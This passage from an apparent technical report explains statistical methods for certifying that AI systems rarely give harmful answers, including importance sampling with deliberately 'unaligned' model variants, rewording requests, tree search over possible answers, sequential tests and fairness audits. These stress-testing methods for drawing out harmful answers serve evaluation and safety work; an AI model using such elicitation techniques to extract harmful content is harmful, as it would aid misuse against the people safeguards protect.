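In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock applied the zero-failure formula to self-driving cars, using the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that it is at least this safe, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. A fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one would pass this test only about 9% of the time. Kalra and Paddock calculate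 that a test with 80% power to show that such a fleet is safer than human drivers would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years of driving by the same hundred cars. More common events need far less driving to test. For the rate of reported injuries, 3.9 million miles without one are enough, and for reported crashes, 1.6 million.

Computing power has since eased one of these limits. In a later article, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) write that simulation makes far longer tests feasible, but that it is then uncertain whether the simulation and the program that checks the results can be trusted. For a language model, this checking program is the judge. They also reject the fixed numerical limits that readers had attributed to them, because what a test can show depends on the system and the budget. The same caution applies to Kaur's minimum rate.

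Developers can also design a system so that no single component has to be extremely reliable. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidelines under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so plants needed separate safety systems. A chatbot developer could add a filter that blocks harmful answers. If 3,688 generations are all harmless and the filter blocks all of 368 known harmful answers, the developer can be 95% confident that both the model's harm rate is at most 0.1% and the filter's miss rate is at most 1%. The rate of harmful answers that get past the filter is then at most 0.001%. Showing this takes about 4,100 trials, instead of the 299,572 needed to test for that rate directly. The result holds only if the filter catches the model's own harmful answers as reliably as the 368 examples. Littlewood and Strigini warn that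 separately developed programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs, and a model and its filter might do so too.

### Using evidence from before the test

The zero-failure test uses none of what a developer already knows about a system. A contributor to the mailing-list discussion *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* considers this unrealistic for cars, because nobody would develop one without precautions that justify some confidence before it reaches the road. Bayesian methods express that confidence as a prior probability and update it with the test results.

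Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask the assessor for only one main judgement: the probability θ that the failure rate is at or below an ambitious goal ε. Among all the prior distributions that fit this judgement, they use the one that gives the least favourable result. If no failures occur, reaching 95% confidence that the rate is below a tolerance p takes approximately

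n = ln[ 19 × (1 − θ) / θ ] / (p − ε)

For cars, the goal is a hundredth of the human death rate. If the assessor is 90% confident that the cars meet this goal, the required distance falls from 275 million miles to 69 million. If the assessor is only 10% confident, the distance rises to 476 million.

Applied to a chatbot with a tolerance of 0.01% and a goal of 0.0001%, the formula gives:

| Prior confidence that the model meets the goal | Harmless generations needed |
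|---|---|
| 10% | about 51,900 |
| 50% | about 29,700 |
| 90% | about 7,500 |
| 95% | 0 |

The result in the last row comes entirely from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini similarly concluded in 1993 that an observer who sees a system run for 1,000 hours without a failure can believe it will probably run for a million only if they believed almost as much before the test. A chatbot developer would have to justify a starting confidence of 90% with evidence such as the record of similar models or the tested performance of a separate filter. An outside regulator may reasonably start with a lower figure.

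Using a neutral prior to avoid the choice doesn't work well either. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* shows that different "noninformative" priors can give conflicting answers when no events have occurred. At a tolerance of 0.01%, a uniform prior requires about 30,000 harmless generations, while the Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, requires about 19,200. The paper recommends using all available information and reporting the full range of uncertainty, instead of choosing a prior to be conservative. For a certificate, Zhao and colleagues' approach is probably safer, because the assessor has to defend only one stated probability instead of a full prior distribution.

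Their method cannot support a rate below the goal, however long the test, because the prior doesn't specify how far below the goal the rate might be. It also requires much more testing once failures occur. In an example with 43 deaths, it requires 78.9 billion miles, while the classical calculation requires about 5 billion.

Updating the system weakens the earlier evidence. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) states that test results support a reliability claim only for the software version tested. Zhao and colleagues allow some of the evidence to carry over. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death and the assessor is 99% confident that the new one is no worse. The new version then needs about 19 million miles of its own. If the assessor is only 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed.

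## Estimating rare behaviour with fewer samples

When a model gives a harmless answer to each of 1,000 prompts, direct counting treats the prompts alike. Yet one prompt may have an elicitation probability, or chance of drawing a harmful answer, of 1 in 100 and another of 1 in a billion. By measuring these probabilities, a tester can estimate rates of harmful answers that are too low to measure by counting.

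Many prompts that look safe eventually fail. Angell and colleagues ran their test of 313 harmful requests on four small models besides Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the share of requests that drew a harmful answer.

| Model | One answer at temperature 0 | At least one of 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
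| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B failed on fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after about 1,000 samples per request it failed on more. If a model never fails on a request in 10,000 tries, its probability of failing on that request could still be as high as 0.03%, at 95% confidence.

### Forecasting from the ten largest probabilities

Anthropic's work on forecasting rare behaviours uses a small set of prompts to predict the highest elicitation probability in a much larger set. The tester estimates the elicitation probability p of every test prompt and converts it to a score:

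score = −ln(−ln p)

The tester then takes the ten highest scores and plots each against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. A straight line through these ten points, extended to smaller shares, gives the forecast. If Q(n) is the score that one prompt in n exceeds, the line is

ln(1/n) = a × Q(n) + b

and the forecast for the worst of n prompts is p = exp(−exp(−Q(n))).

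The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values approximately follows one of three standard distributions. Anthropic assumes that the largest score follows one of them, the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail is a straight line on this plot.

On such a line, every tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by the same factor. Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts the highest elicitation probability is 1 in 10,000 and the tenth highest is 1 in a million. In powers of ten, the exponent has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two thirds. The forecast applies that factor again for each further step:

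| Number of prompts | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 (measured) |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 (measured) |
| 10,000 | 1 in 464 (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 (forecast) |

Anthropic tested this on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. It used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a normal curve to all the scores. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

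The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the errors were below one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have averaged at least 3.5, which is a factor of more than 3,000. Increasing the number of test prompts from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error by about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

For most of these results, Anthropic calculated the probability of one particular harmful sentence instead of sampling the model's answers. This takes a single run of the model per prompt, but it ignores every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic sampled 100 to 500 answers per prompt and searched them for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, though these elicitation probabilities were much higher and so easier to measure. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted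 whether the worst prompt would fail more than half the time.

Repeated sampling removes most of the saving. Sampling 100 answers to each of 1,000 prompts takes 100,000 generations, over three times as many as the zero-failure test needs for a tolerance of 0.01%. A hundred answers per prompt are also too few to measure a probability much below 1%.

A developer may care less about the worst prompt than about the chance of any failure during deployment. If each of n prompts gets one answer, that chance is

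1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If each of 100,000 prompts has a one-in-a-million chance of eliciting a behaviour, the chance that at least one does so is 9.5%. Anthropic forecast this chance for up to 500,000 prompts using a sample of 1,000, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude. Its forecasts have no confidence bounds and assume that deployment prompts come from the same population as the test prompts.

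### Importance sampling

Importance sampling can measure a low elicitation probability without waiting for the original model to fail. The tester draws answers from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often. Each harmful answer then counts only in proportion to how likely the original model was to give it. For k answers x₁ to x_k to one prompt,

estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

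where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for a harmless one, p(x) is the probability that the original model gives the answer, and q(x) is the probability that the altered model does. The ratio p/q is the answer's weight. The tester calculates p and q by multiplying each model's probabilities for the successive tokens.

Suppose the original model has two harmful answers to a prompt, a blunt one with a probability of 0.002% and a subtle one with a probability of 0.008%. The altered model gives them 10% and 40% of the time, so both have a weight of 0.0002. About 250 of 500 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the estimate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500, or 0.01%, which matches the original model's true rate. The standard error is about 4.5% of the estimate. Direct sampling would need about five million answers for the same precision.

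Now suppose the altered model gives the blunt answer 50% of the time and the subtle one only once in a million. The weights become 0.00004 and 80. Nearly every sample of 500 contains no subtle answer and gives an estimate of about 0.002%, a fifth of the true rate, yet the standard error still appears to be only about 4.5% of the estimate. About one sample in 2,000 contains a subtle answer, which raises the estimate to about 16%. The estimates are correct on average, but almost every individual estimate is wrong. If the altered model can never give the subtle answer, the average is also too low.

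Angell and colleagues reduce this risk by mixing some of the original model's probabilities into the altered model's at each token, so that no answer becomes impossible. The weights can still be very large, in principle up to 2¹⁰⁰ for a 100-token answer with an equal mix at each token.

On harmful requests, importance sampling matched the results of direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates near 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 500 direct samples would contain no harmful answer 95% of the time. The estimates are still rough, because even with a 20-fold saving, 500 samples are only about as informative as 10,000 direct samples, which would contain one harmful answer on average. The method also worked for two other behaviours, flattering the user and inventing facts, on 20 prompts each.

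The comparison does not cover the rarest failures. Angell and colleagues checked the estimates against 10,000 direct samples per request and excluded requests whose samples contained no harmful answer. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was 5 in a trillion, which is too low to confirm with any feasible number of direct samples.

A precise estimate for one prompt may also be a poor guide to a slightly different one. When Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times, without trying to trick the model under test, the estimated probability often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, it rose from about 1 in 8 million with the original wording to 28% with the worst rewording.

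### Finding failures without examples

Building the altered model can require examples of the failure, which are hard to get if the failure is rare. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by training the altered model on a signal that rises as the failure becomes more likely. For a destructive command that requires special permissions, the signal could be the probability of the command alone.

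The method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, even with training included, for events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion. Each event was the appearance of a particular token in a small model's output, and the events were chosen because their true probabilities could be worked out independently. Whether an output is harmful is much harder to define and check than whether it contains a particular token.

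Other methods keep the original model and guide the search. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes multilevel splitting, which writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. If an answer has to pass four stages to become harmful, and a tenth of the answers that reach each stage pass it, the overall probability is 1 in 10,000. With 1,000 independent samples at each stage, or 4,000 in total, the estimate has a standard error of about 19% of its value. Direct sampling would need about 278,000 samples for the same precision. The tester needs a score for how close an answer is to being harmful, and if that score misses one route to harm, the estimate will omit that route's contribution to the probability.

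*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) similarly uses more of the budget on partial answers that look likely to become harmful. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) makes a series of small edits to an answer and accepts or rejects each one, so that rare answers come up more often. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, this approach found no examples of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

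### Interpolating between two models

A tester can also blend the altered model with the original by combining their scores for the possible next tokens at each step and sampling from the result. The tester measures how the failure rate falls as the blend shifts toward the original, using blends where failures are still common, then extrapolates to the original model.

Suppose 10% of answers are harmful when the original model has 40% of the weight in the blend, and 1% are harmful when it has 60%. If the logarithm of the harmful rate is linear in the weight, each further 20 points of weight divide the rate by ten, so the original model's own rate is 0.01%. With 1,000 generations at each of these two blends, the 95% interval for the extrapolated rate runs from about 0.0015% to 0.066%, even if the relationship is exactly linear. That interval is wide, but 2,000 samples taken directly from the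 original model would contain no harmful answers 82% of the time.

No theory guarantees the straight line. The altered model may mostly give blunt harmful answers, while the original most often fails in a subtle way. The measured rates would then fall as the blunt answers became rarer, and the extrapolation would leave out most of the original model's harm.

### Bounding the number of tries before a failure

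*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) gives a way to predict how many answers a model will give to a prompt before the first unsafe one. It uses conformal prediction, which adjusts predictions on held-out data until they hold at a chosen rate. The tester trains a program to predict this number from the prompt's text, then samples answers to new prompts and checks how often unsafe answers come sooner than predicted. The tester then lowers the predictions until this happens at most 10% of the time.

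The method requires only sampling and judging answers, so it doesn't need access to the model's internals. The prediction program can be inaccurate and the answers to a prompt can depend on each other, but the prompts must be drawn independently from one population. Davidov and colleagues tested the method by having Llama 3.2 1B complete 99,442 half-sentences, using about 30 million responses. Coverage stayed close to the 90% target. After the initial sampling, new prompts need no further sampling, so the method is useful for deciding which ones to check further.

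The 90% coverage is an average over prompts, so it does not guarantee a low harm rate. Suppose one prompt in ten always draws an unsafe answer and the others never do. Predicting "at least 1,000 tries" for every prompt would be right for 90% of prompts, yet 10% of all answers would be unsafe. Davidov and colleagues also warn that the coverage may not hold within a subgroup or among the prompts with the highest predictions. To certify a harm rate below 0.01%, a tester would still need the direct test, showing that the first answer is safe for at least 99.99% of prompts.

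### Searching the tree of possible answers

A model's possible answers to a prompt form a tree. Each branch is a token with a known probability, and multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of that answer. A tester can search part of the tree and add up the probabilities of the harmful answers found there. The unexplored branches can only add to this total, so the total is a guaranteed lower bound on the elicitation probability, given the judge's verdicts.

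*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) directs the search towards branches that look likely to become harmful. For one dangerous request to Llama-3.2-3B, a search of 1,000 tokens gave a lower bound of about 4 in 10 million on the probability of failure. Ordinary sampling with the same number of tokens found no failures and gave an upper bound of 5.2%. The search proves that the model can fail, but it does not lower that upper bound. It also stops as soon as a partial answer is harmful, which assumes that nothing the model adds later could make the answer harmless.

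In *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) calculate lower and upper bounds on the violation rate. Their program always extends the most probable unfinished answer and tracks how much probability remains unresolved. If the acceptable answers found so far account for 90% of the probability and the violations for 3%, the remaining 7% could be either, so the violation rate is between 3% and 10%. To certify a tolerance of 0.01%, the search would have to show that at least 99.99% of the probability leads to acceptable answers.

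That is far beyond the published results. Wadhwa and colleagues called a prompt risky if more than 10% of the answers broke a rule, and they limited answers to 16 or 32 tokens. They tested Qwen3-4B on 300 coding prompts and showed that 103 were risky and 54 were safe, but could not settle the other 143. Their program identified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as a sampling method with the same budget. However, the sampling method also had to give bounds that hold with certainty, so it counted only the probabilities of the distinct answers it had drawn. A tester who accepts 95% confidence instead can certify a prompt at the 10% threshold by sampling 29 answers, if all of them are acceptable.

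A partial search can still reveal differences between models that don't show up in single answers. In *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026) tested four models that gave no harmful answers to 100 requests at temperature 0. When they searched the models' possible answers, the harmful share ranged from 0.4% for two Qwen2.5 models to 21.1% for Mistral-7B. A low share doesn't prove that a model is safe, because the search drops improbable branches. If it keeps 90% of the probability at each of ten tokens, it may cover only 35% of the total.

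### Whether these methods replace direct testing

All of these methods depend on a reliable judge, but they differ in the access they need and in what they establish.

| Method | Access | Main assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast from the ten largest probabilities | Token probabilities, or many answers per prompt | The line continues beyond the test prompts | Estimate |
| Importance sampling | An altered model and both models' token probabilities | The altered model gives every important kind of failure often enough | Estimate |
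| Interpolation | An altered model and both models' token scores | The trend continues to the original model | Estimate |
| Conformal bound | Answers only | Prompts are independent draws from one population | Guarantee for prompts on average |
| Search for a lower bound | Model weights | Later text cannot undo a harm | Guarantee that the rate is at least a given value |
| Search for two-sided bounds | Token probabilities | Answers are short enough to search | Guarantee for one prompt, often with a wide range |

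Direct testing takes about 1/p samples to see one event of probability p, as *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) notes. For a given prompt, importance sampling can do much better. Rearranging a variance formula from Yang and colleagues gives the number of samples it needs:

k = (1 − r + χ²) / (r × e²)

where r is the altered model's failure rate, e is the standard error as a fraction of the true rate, and χ² measures how uneven the weights of the harmful answers are. The original rate p does not appear in the formula. If the altered model fails half the time and all the weights are equal, 25 samples give a standard error of 20%, however rare the failure is in the original model. Direct sampling needs 250,000 when p is 0.01%. The savings of 10 to 20 times that Angell and colleagues found are much smaller than this, probably because real weights are very uneven.

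A certificate also has to rule out failures that nobody has seen, which a sample from the altered model cannot do. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the observed weights cannot certify that the sample covers unobserved failures. To guard against such failures, a tester could draw half of the answers from the original model. But ruling out a hidden kind of failure with a rate of 0.01% would still take 29,956 harmless answers from the original model, as many as the direct test.

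The same limit applies to the choice of prompts. If all the failures come from one prompt in 10,000, a tester who calculates exact elicitation probabilities for 1,000 random prompts will probably get zero for all of them. Finding the failures still takes as many random prompts as the direct test. Reducing the number of samples per prompt helps most when failures are spread thinly over many prompts, which a tester cannot assume in advance.

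These estimates are more useful for rejecting a model or planning a direct test than for replacing the test. If a model's estimated harm rate on a random sample of prompts is well above the tolerance, the developer can fix the model before running 30,000 generations. If the estimate is below the tolerance, it helps the tester decide how many harmful answers the direct test should allow.

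## Stopping early without invalidating the result

The sample sizes so far assume that the tester fixes the number of responses in advance and analyses them once. But results arrive one at a time, and a tester who pays for each one will want to stop as soon as the result looks clear. Stopping early with an ordinary test makes wrong certificates more likely. Sequential tests are designed to allow early stopping, but they require somewhat stronger evidence.

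### Why repeated checks inflate the error rate

Medical researchers met this problem decades ago. Suppose two treatments are equally good, and researchers apply an ordinary test at the 5% level each time another batch of patients finishes the trial. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives the chance that at least one of these tests comes out significant:

| Number of tests | Chance of a false positive |
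|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |

If researchers never stop testing, the p-value will eventually drop below 0.05, as *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis* notes.

The same thing happens in certification. Suppose the tolerance is 1%, and the tester recalculates the 95% Clopper-Pearson upper bound after every response and certifies the model as soon as the bound falls to 1%. The model can pass after 299 responses with no failures, 473 with one, 628 with two, and so on. A model with a failure rate of exactly 1% has a 5% chance of passing at the first of these points, but because it can also pass at later ones, its total chance of passing within about 1,050 responses is roughly 13%. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) likewise warns that continuing a test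 of a driver-assistance system gives a substandard system another chance to pass by luck.

Some early stops don't invalidate the result. For example, if the model fails on the 40th response of a zero-failure test, the tester can stop there because the model can no longer pass.

A tester who can fix the number of checks in advance can also use a stricter threshold at each one. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* describes two common schemes. With five checks, Pocock's threshold is 2.41 standard errors at every check, instead of 1.96. O'Brien and Fleming's falls from 4.56 at the first check to 2.04 at the last, so testing rarely stops early but loses little power at the final check.

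### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

Abraham Wald's test, published in 1945, lets the tester check after every response whether to stop. The tester picks two failure rates to tell apart and keeps a running score of how strongly the responses favor one rate over the other.

Suppose the tolerance is 1%, the tester hopes that the true failure rate is 0.1%, and the target for each kind of error is 5%. The score starts at zero and changes with each response:

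harmless response: ln(0.999/0.990) = +0.00905

harmful response: ln(0.001/0.010) = −2.303

Each number is the natural logarithm of the response's probability at a rate of 0.1% divided by its probability at a rate of 1%. The tester certifies the model if the score reaches ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.944, and fails it if the score falls to −2.944. Otherwise, the tester draws another response. *Statistical Verification of Quantitative Hyperproperties* (2026) gives the general formulas for the two limits.

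A model with no failures passes after 326 responses, because 2.944/0.00905 is 325.4. Each failure adds about 254 harmless responses to the number the model needs to pass. One failure alone never fails the model, but two within the first 185 responses do.

The fixed zero-failure test needs only 299 responses. It can be shorter because a single bad response fails the model, but this also means it fails many good models.

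| Test | Responses when the true rate is 0.1% | Chance of passing at 0.1% | Chance of passing at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, no failures allowed | 299 | 74% | 5% |
| Fixed, two failures allowed | 628 | 97% | 5% |
| Wald's test | about 415 on average | 98% | 5.1% |

Wald's test has about the same power as the fixed test that allows two failures, but needs a third fewer responses on average. Its limits are approximate, so the last figure slightly exceeds 5%. At a tolerance of 0.01% and a hoped-for failure rate of 0.001%, certification takes about 32,700 responses if none fail, and each failure adds about 25,600.

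The test takes longest when a model's true rate falls between the two rates. At a true rate of about 0.4%, it takes over 500 responses on average and passes the model about 55% of the time. The higher of the two rates should be no greater than the tolerance. If the tester set the tolerance at 0.5% but still used 0.1% and 1% in the test, a model with a true rate of 0.6% would exceed the tolerance and still pass about a quarter of the time. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* advises setting both rates stricter than the acceptable threshold.

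*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) applies Wald's sequential test to AI agents, where one complex run can cost $5 to $15. A test with a fixed number of runs needs about 100 per scenario to detect a 10-point drop in an agent's success rate, so running a suite of 50 scenarios once costs $25,000 to $75,000. Bhardwaj reports that the sequential test needed 78% fewer runs. But these tests check whether an agent has become worse after an update, and a 10-point drop is far easier to measure than a failure rate of 0.1%.

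### Betting against the hypothesis

Wald's test requires the tester to fix both rates and both limits beforehand, but an e-process gives more freedom. To certify a model, the tester imagines starting with $1 and betting against the hypothesis that the failure rate is at or above the tolerance. The tester bets on each response before seeing it, at odds that give no expected profit if the hypothesis is true. The tester's wealth is the e-process. If it grows large, either the hypothesis is false or the tester has been very lucky.

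Ville's inequality limits that luck. If the hypothesis is true, then

P( wealth ever reaches 1/α ) ≤ α

For an α of 5%, the chance that $1 ever becomes $20 is at most 5%, however long the game lasts. The tester can therefore check after every response, stop for any reason, and certify the model if the wealth has reached $20.

One fair bet multiplies the wealth by 0.999/0.99 after a harmless response and by 0.1 after a harmful one. If the failure rate is 1%, the average multiplier is

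0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1

and if the rate is higher, the average is below 1. This is Wald's score in another form, since the score is the logarithm of this wealth. With a target of $20, a clean run takes 332 responses instead of 326, and the chance of a wrong certificate is strictly at most 5%.

The tester can bet more boldly or more cautiously, depending on the failure rate they expect:

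| Failure rate the bet assumes | Clean responses needed | Extra harmless responses per failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | None are enough, because all the money is gone |
| 0.1% | 332 | about 254 |
| 0.5% | 595 | about 138 |

The first row is the zero-failure test, which is the same as betting everything on every response being harmless. A poorly chosen bet slows the test but does not make a wrong certificate more likely. If the true rate is 0.5%, a tester who bets as if it were 0.1% will lose money over time and probably never certify the model. A tester who bets as if it were 0.5% will need about 1,900 responses on average.

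A tester can also multiply e-values from different times, as *Statistically Valid Post-Training Hyperparameter Selection* (2026) explains. If the tester runs out of budget after 166 clean responses, with wealth at $4.50, another 166 clean responses next month bring it to just over $20. The tester has to carry over losses too, because leaving out a run that went badly would void the guarantee.

A confidence sequence applies the same idea to estimation. The tester runs a separate set of bets against each possible failure rate, and the interval consists of the rates for which the wealth has never reached $20. In at least 95% of repeated tests, the true rate lies inside the interval at every sample size. An ordinary 95% interval guarantees 95% coverage only at one sample size chosen in advance.

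Confidence sequences are wider than ordinary confidence intervals. For rates near 50%, 1,067 independent responses give an ordinary margin of error of 3 points. One standard confidence sequence, tuned to that sample size, gives a margin of 4.6 points. Reducing its margin to 3 points takes about 2,560 responses, or 2.4 times as many.

### Fairness audits by betting

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, use this method to compare two groups. In each round, the auditor sees one decision from each group and multiplies the wealth by

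1 + λ × (Y₀ − Y₁)

where Y₀ and Y₁ are 1 for a favourable decision and 0 for an unfavourable one, and λ is the size and direction of the bet. If λ is 0.2 and only the first person gets a favourable decision, the wealth grows by 20%. If only the second does, it shrinks by 20%. When the groups have equal rates, gains and losses balance on average. An algorithm updates λ after each round, using past decisions, so that the wealth grows quickly if one group does better.

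The expected number of rounds to detect a true gap of Δ is at most on the order of

(1/Δ²) × ln( 1/(Δ²α) )

If the auditor allows gaps up to a tolerance ε, Δ − ε replaces Δ in this formula. For a true gap of 7 points, raising the tolerance from zero to 5 points increases the bound about 16-fold.

Chugg and colleagues tested the betting test on credit, census and insurance data. They compared it with running an ordinary test on each new batch of data and stopping at the first significant result, which greatly inflated the false-positive rate. Halving the permitted error rate for each successive batch corrects this as long as the model and population stay the same, but the corrected tests usually took longer than the betting test to detect unfairness. The betting test also kept its error rate when a fair model was replaced by an unfair one partway through.

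These bets are against fairness, so winning them shows that the model is unfair, but failing to win does not show that it is fair. To certify a gap of less than 5 points, the auditor has to reverse the bets and track two wealths, multiplying one by 1 + λ(0.05 − (Y₀ − Y₁)) and the other by 1 + λ(0.05 + (Y₀ − Y₁)), with a positive λ. The model passes only if both reach $20, just as an equivalence test has to reject differences beyond both margins.

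Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, studied how much an auditor gains from seeing more than a model's decisions. They audited small networks that predict whether a person earns over $50,000, comparing men and women with a tolerance of 5 points. The auditor saw either the yes-or-no decisions, the predicted probabilities, or the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. The average numbers of queries were:

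| Data and model | True gap | Decisions | Probabilities | Raw scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACS, fully trained | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 2,157 | 708 |
| ACS, briefly trained | 8.9 points | 2,412 | 2,406 | 691 |
| Adult, fully trained | 17.2 points | 191 | 94 | 77 |
| Adult, briefly trained | 17.1 points | 215 | 114 | 75 |

A fixed audit would have used 4,000 queries each time. It was also more reliable on ACS, a public dataset, where it reached the right verdict in 95% to 100% of runs. The sequential audit of decisions reached the right verdict in 70% to 75% of runs and was inconclusive in the rest. On Adult, another public dataset, the two models' rates of correctly identifying high earners differed between groups by 7.5 and 8.2 percentage points, and most runs of this comparison ended without a verdict. The probabilities and raw scores measure a slightly different gap from the one in the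 decisions.

The paper uses a likelihood-ratio test with limits borrowed from Wald and does not claim an exact error rate for it. The test favors the model, because its nominal chance of wrongly flagging a fair model as unfair is 5%, while its nominal chance of clearing an unfair one is 20%. A certifier would want the second figure to be 5% as well, which would move the limit for clearing a model from −1.56 to about −2.9 and make audits of compliant models longer.

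### Searching for a subgroup that fails

All these tests fix the population in advance. Auditors often work differently, following up on whatever looks suspicious. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, show what an auditor can conclude from such a search. They call a subgroup a failure mode if it makes up at least a set share of the population, such as 5%, and the model's average score on it is below a threshold. They then test two hypotheses:

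- The model's null hypothesis is that no failure mode exists.
- The auditor's null hypothesis is that the auditor's search will, within a set budget, settle on subgroups where the model fails.

The auditor picks a subgroup, draws a case from it and bets that the model will do badly on that case. If the auditor's wealth reaches $20, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis that every subgroup is above the threshold and concludes that a failure mode exists. The test is valid however the auditor chooses the subgroups, because no betting strategy makes money on average if the null hypothesis is true.

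Rejecting the auditor's null hypothesis means that the model has passed the audit, which is weaker than certifying that no failure mode exists. Suppose the threshold is 85%, and the model is right 60% of the time on the 5% of questions written in one dialect and 95% of the time on the rest. If the dialect is equally common in every topic, an auditor who searches only by topic will find an average of about 93% in each, and the model will pass. Zhou and colleagues prove that, as the budget grows without limit, passing amounts to certification if the auditor's strategy is certain to find a failure mode eventually whenever one exists. A strategy that keeps sampling at random while learning to predict the model's score can meet this condition. But an auditor with a finite budget cannot confirm from the audit itself that the strategy would have found a failure mode in time.

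They also prove that the auditor cannot usefully test the second hypothesis before using up the budget, because until then a search that is about to find a failure mode can look exactly like one that never will.

Simulations on 448 science questions used a model whose accuracy in chemistry had been lowered, with the threshold set at 85%. An auditor who already knew where the weakness was could prove it with 15 to 25 observations. Auditors who searched adaptively needed more, and those who followed a fixed sampling plan often passed models that had a failure mode. On a real system that extracts social information from medical notes, accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories, and the adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the worst ones.

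The paper's headline result, that an audit can reach a rigorous conclusion with as few as 20 observations, is therefore about detecting a large weakness in the right place. Passing takes more observations. The main simulations had a budget of 40, after which each correct answer can multiply the wealth by at most 1/0.85. Even if every answer is correct, reaching $20 takes at least 19 more observations, for a total of 59. If 20 responses drawn at random are all harmless, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is still 13.9%.

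### Choosing the next prompt

Other methods keep the population fixed but choose which of its prompts to score next. *CELEUS* (2026) estimates a large model's error rate on a benchmark with the help of a smaller model, which predicts the large model's errors on prompts that nobody has scored yet. The tester scores more of the prompts where these predictions are most uncertain and weights the results to correct for the uneven selection. The procedure stops when its confidence sequence is 5 points wide, or ±2.5. The median numbers of scored responses were:

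| Benchmark | Plain confidence sequence | Improved sequence, random selection | With the smaller model and chosen prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 6,889 | 3,844 | 3,156 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 8,144 | 5,110 | 3,242 |
| AG News (topics) | 15,336 | 8,298 | 5,840 |

The last column is 54% to 62% below the first, but the baseline requires many samples. A fixed random sample of 1,537 gives an ordinary margin of ±2.5 points at worst. A tester who wants to be able to stop at any time needs about two to four times as many, even with the smaller model's help. The method also needs the large model's output on every prompt in the benchmark and saves only scoring, so it suits a tester whose main expense is human review.

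Adaptive selection can invalidate the guarantee if the analysis doesn't account for it. Cer-Eval, an earlier method, divides the benchmark into groups and revises them as results come in. In a simulation designed to expose this problem, Cer-Eval's nominal 95% intervals missed the true value 16.1% of the time, compared with 2.1% for *CELEUS*.

Choosing questions by how informative they are expected to be can also fail to save any samples. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses earlier models' records to predict which questions will be most informative about a new model. On some datasets, choosing questions uniformly at random worked better. The predictions can be wrong, and a question that the tester is unlikely to choose gets a very large weight when it does come up, so the tester has to keep every bet small to avoid bankruptcy.

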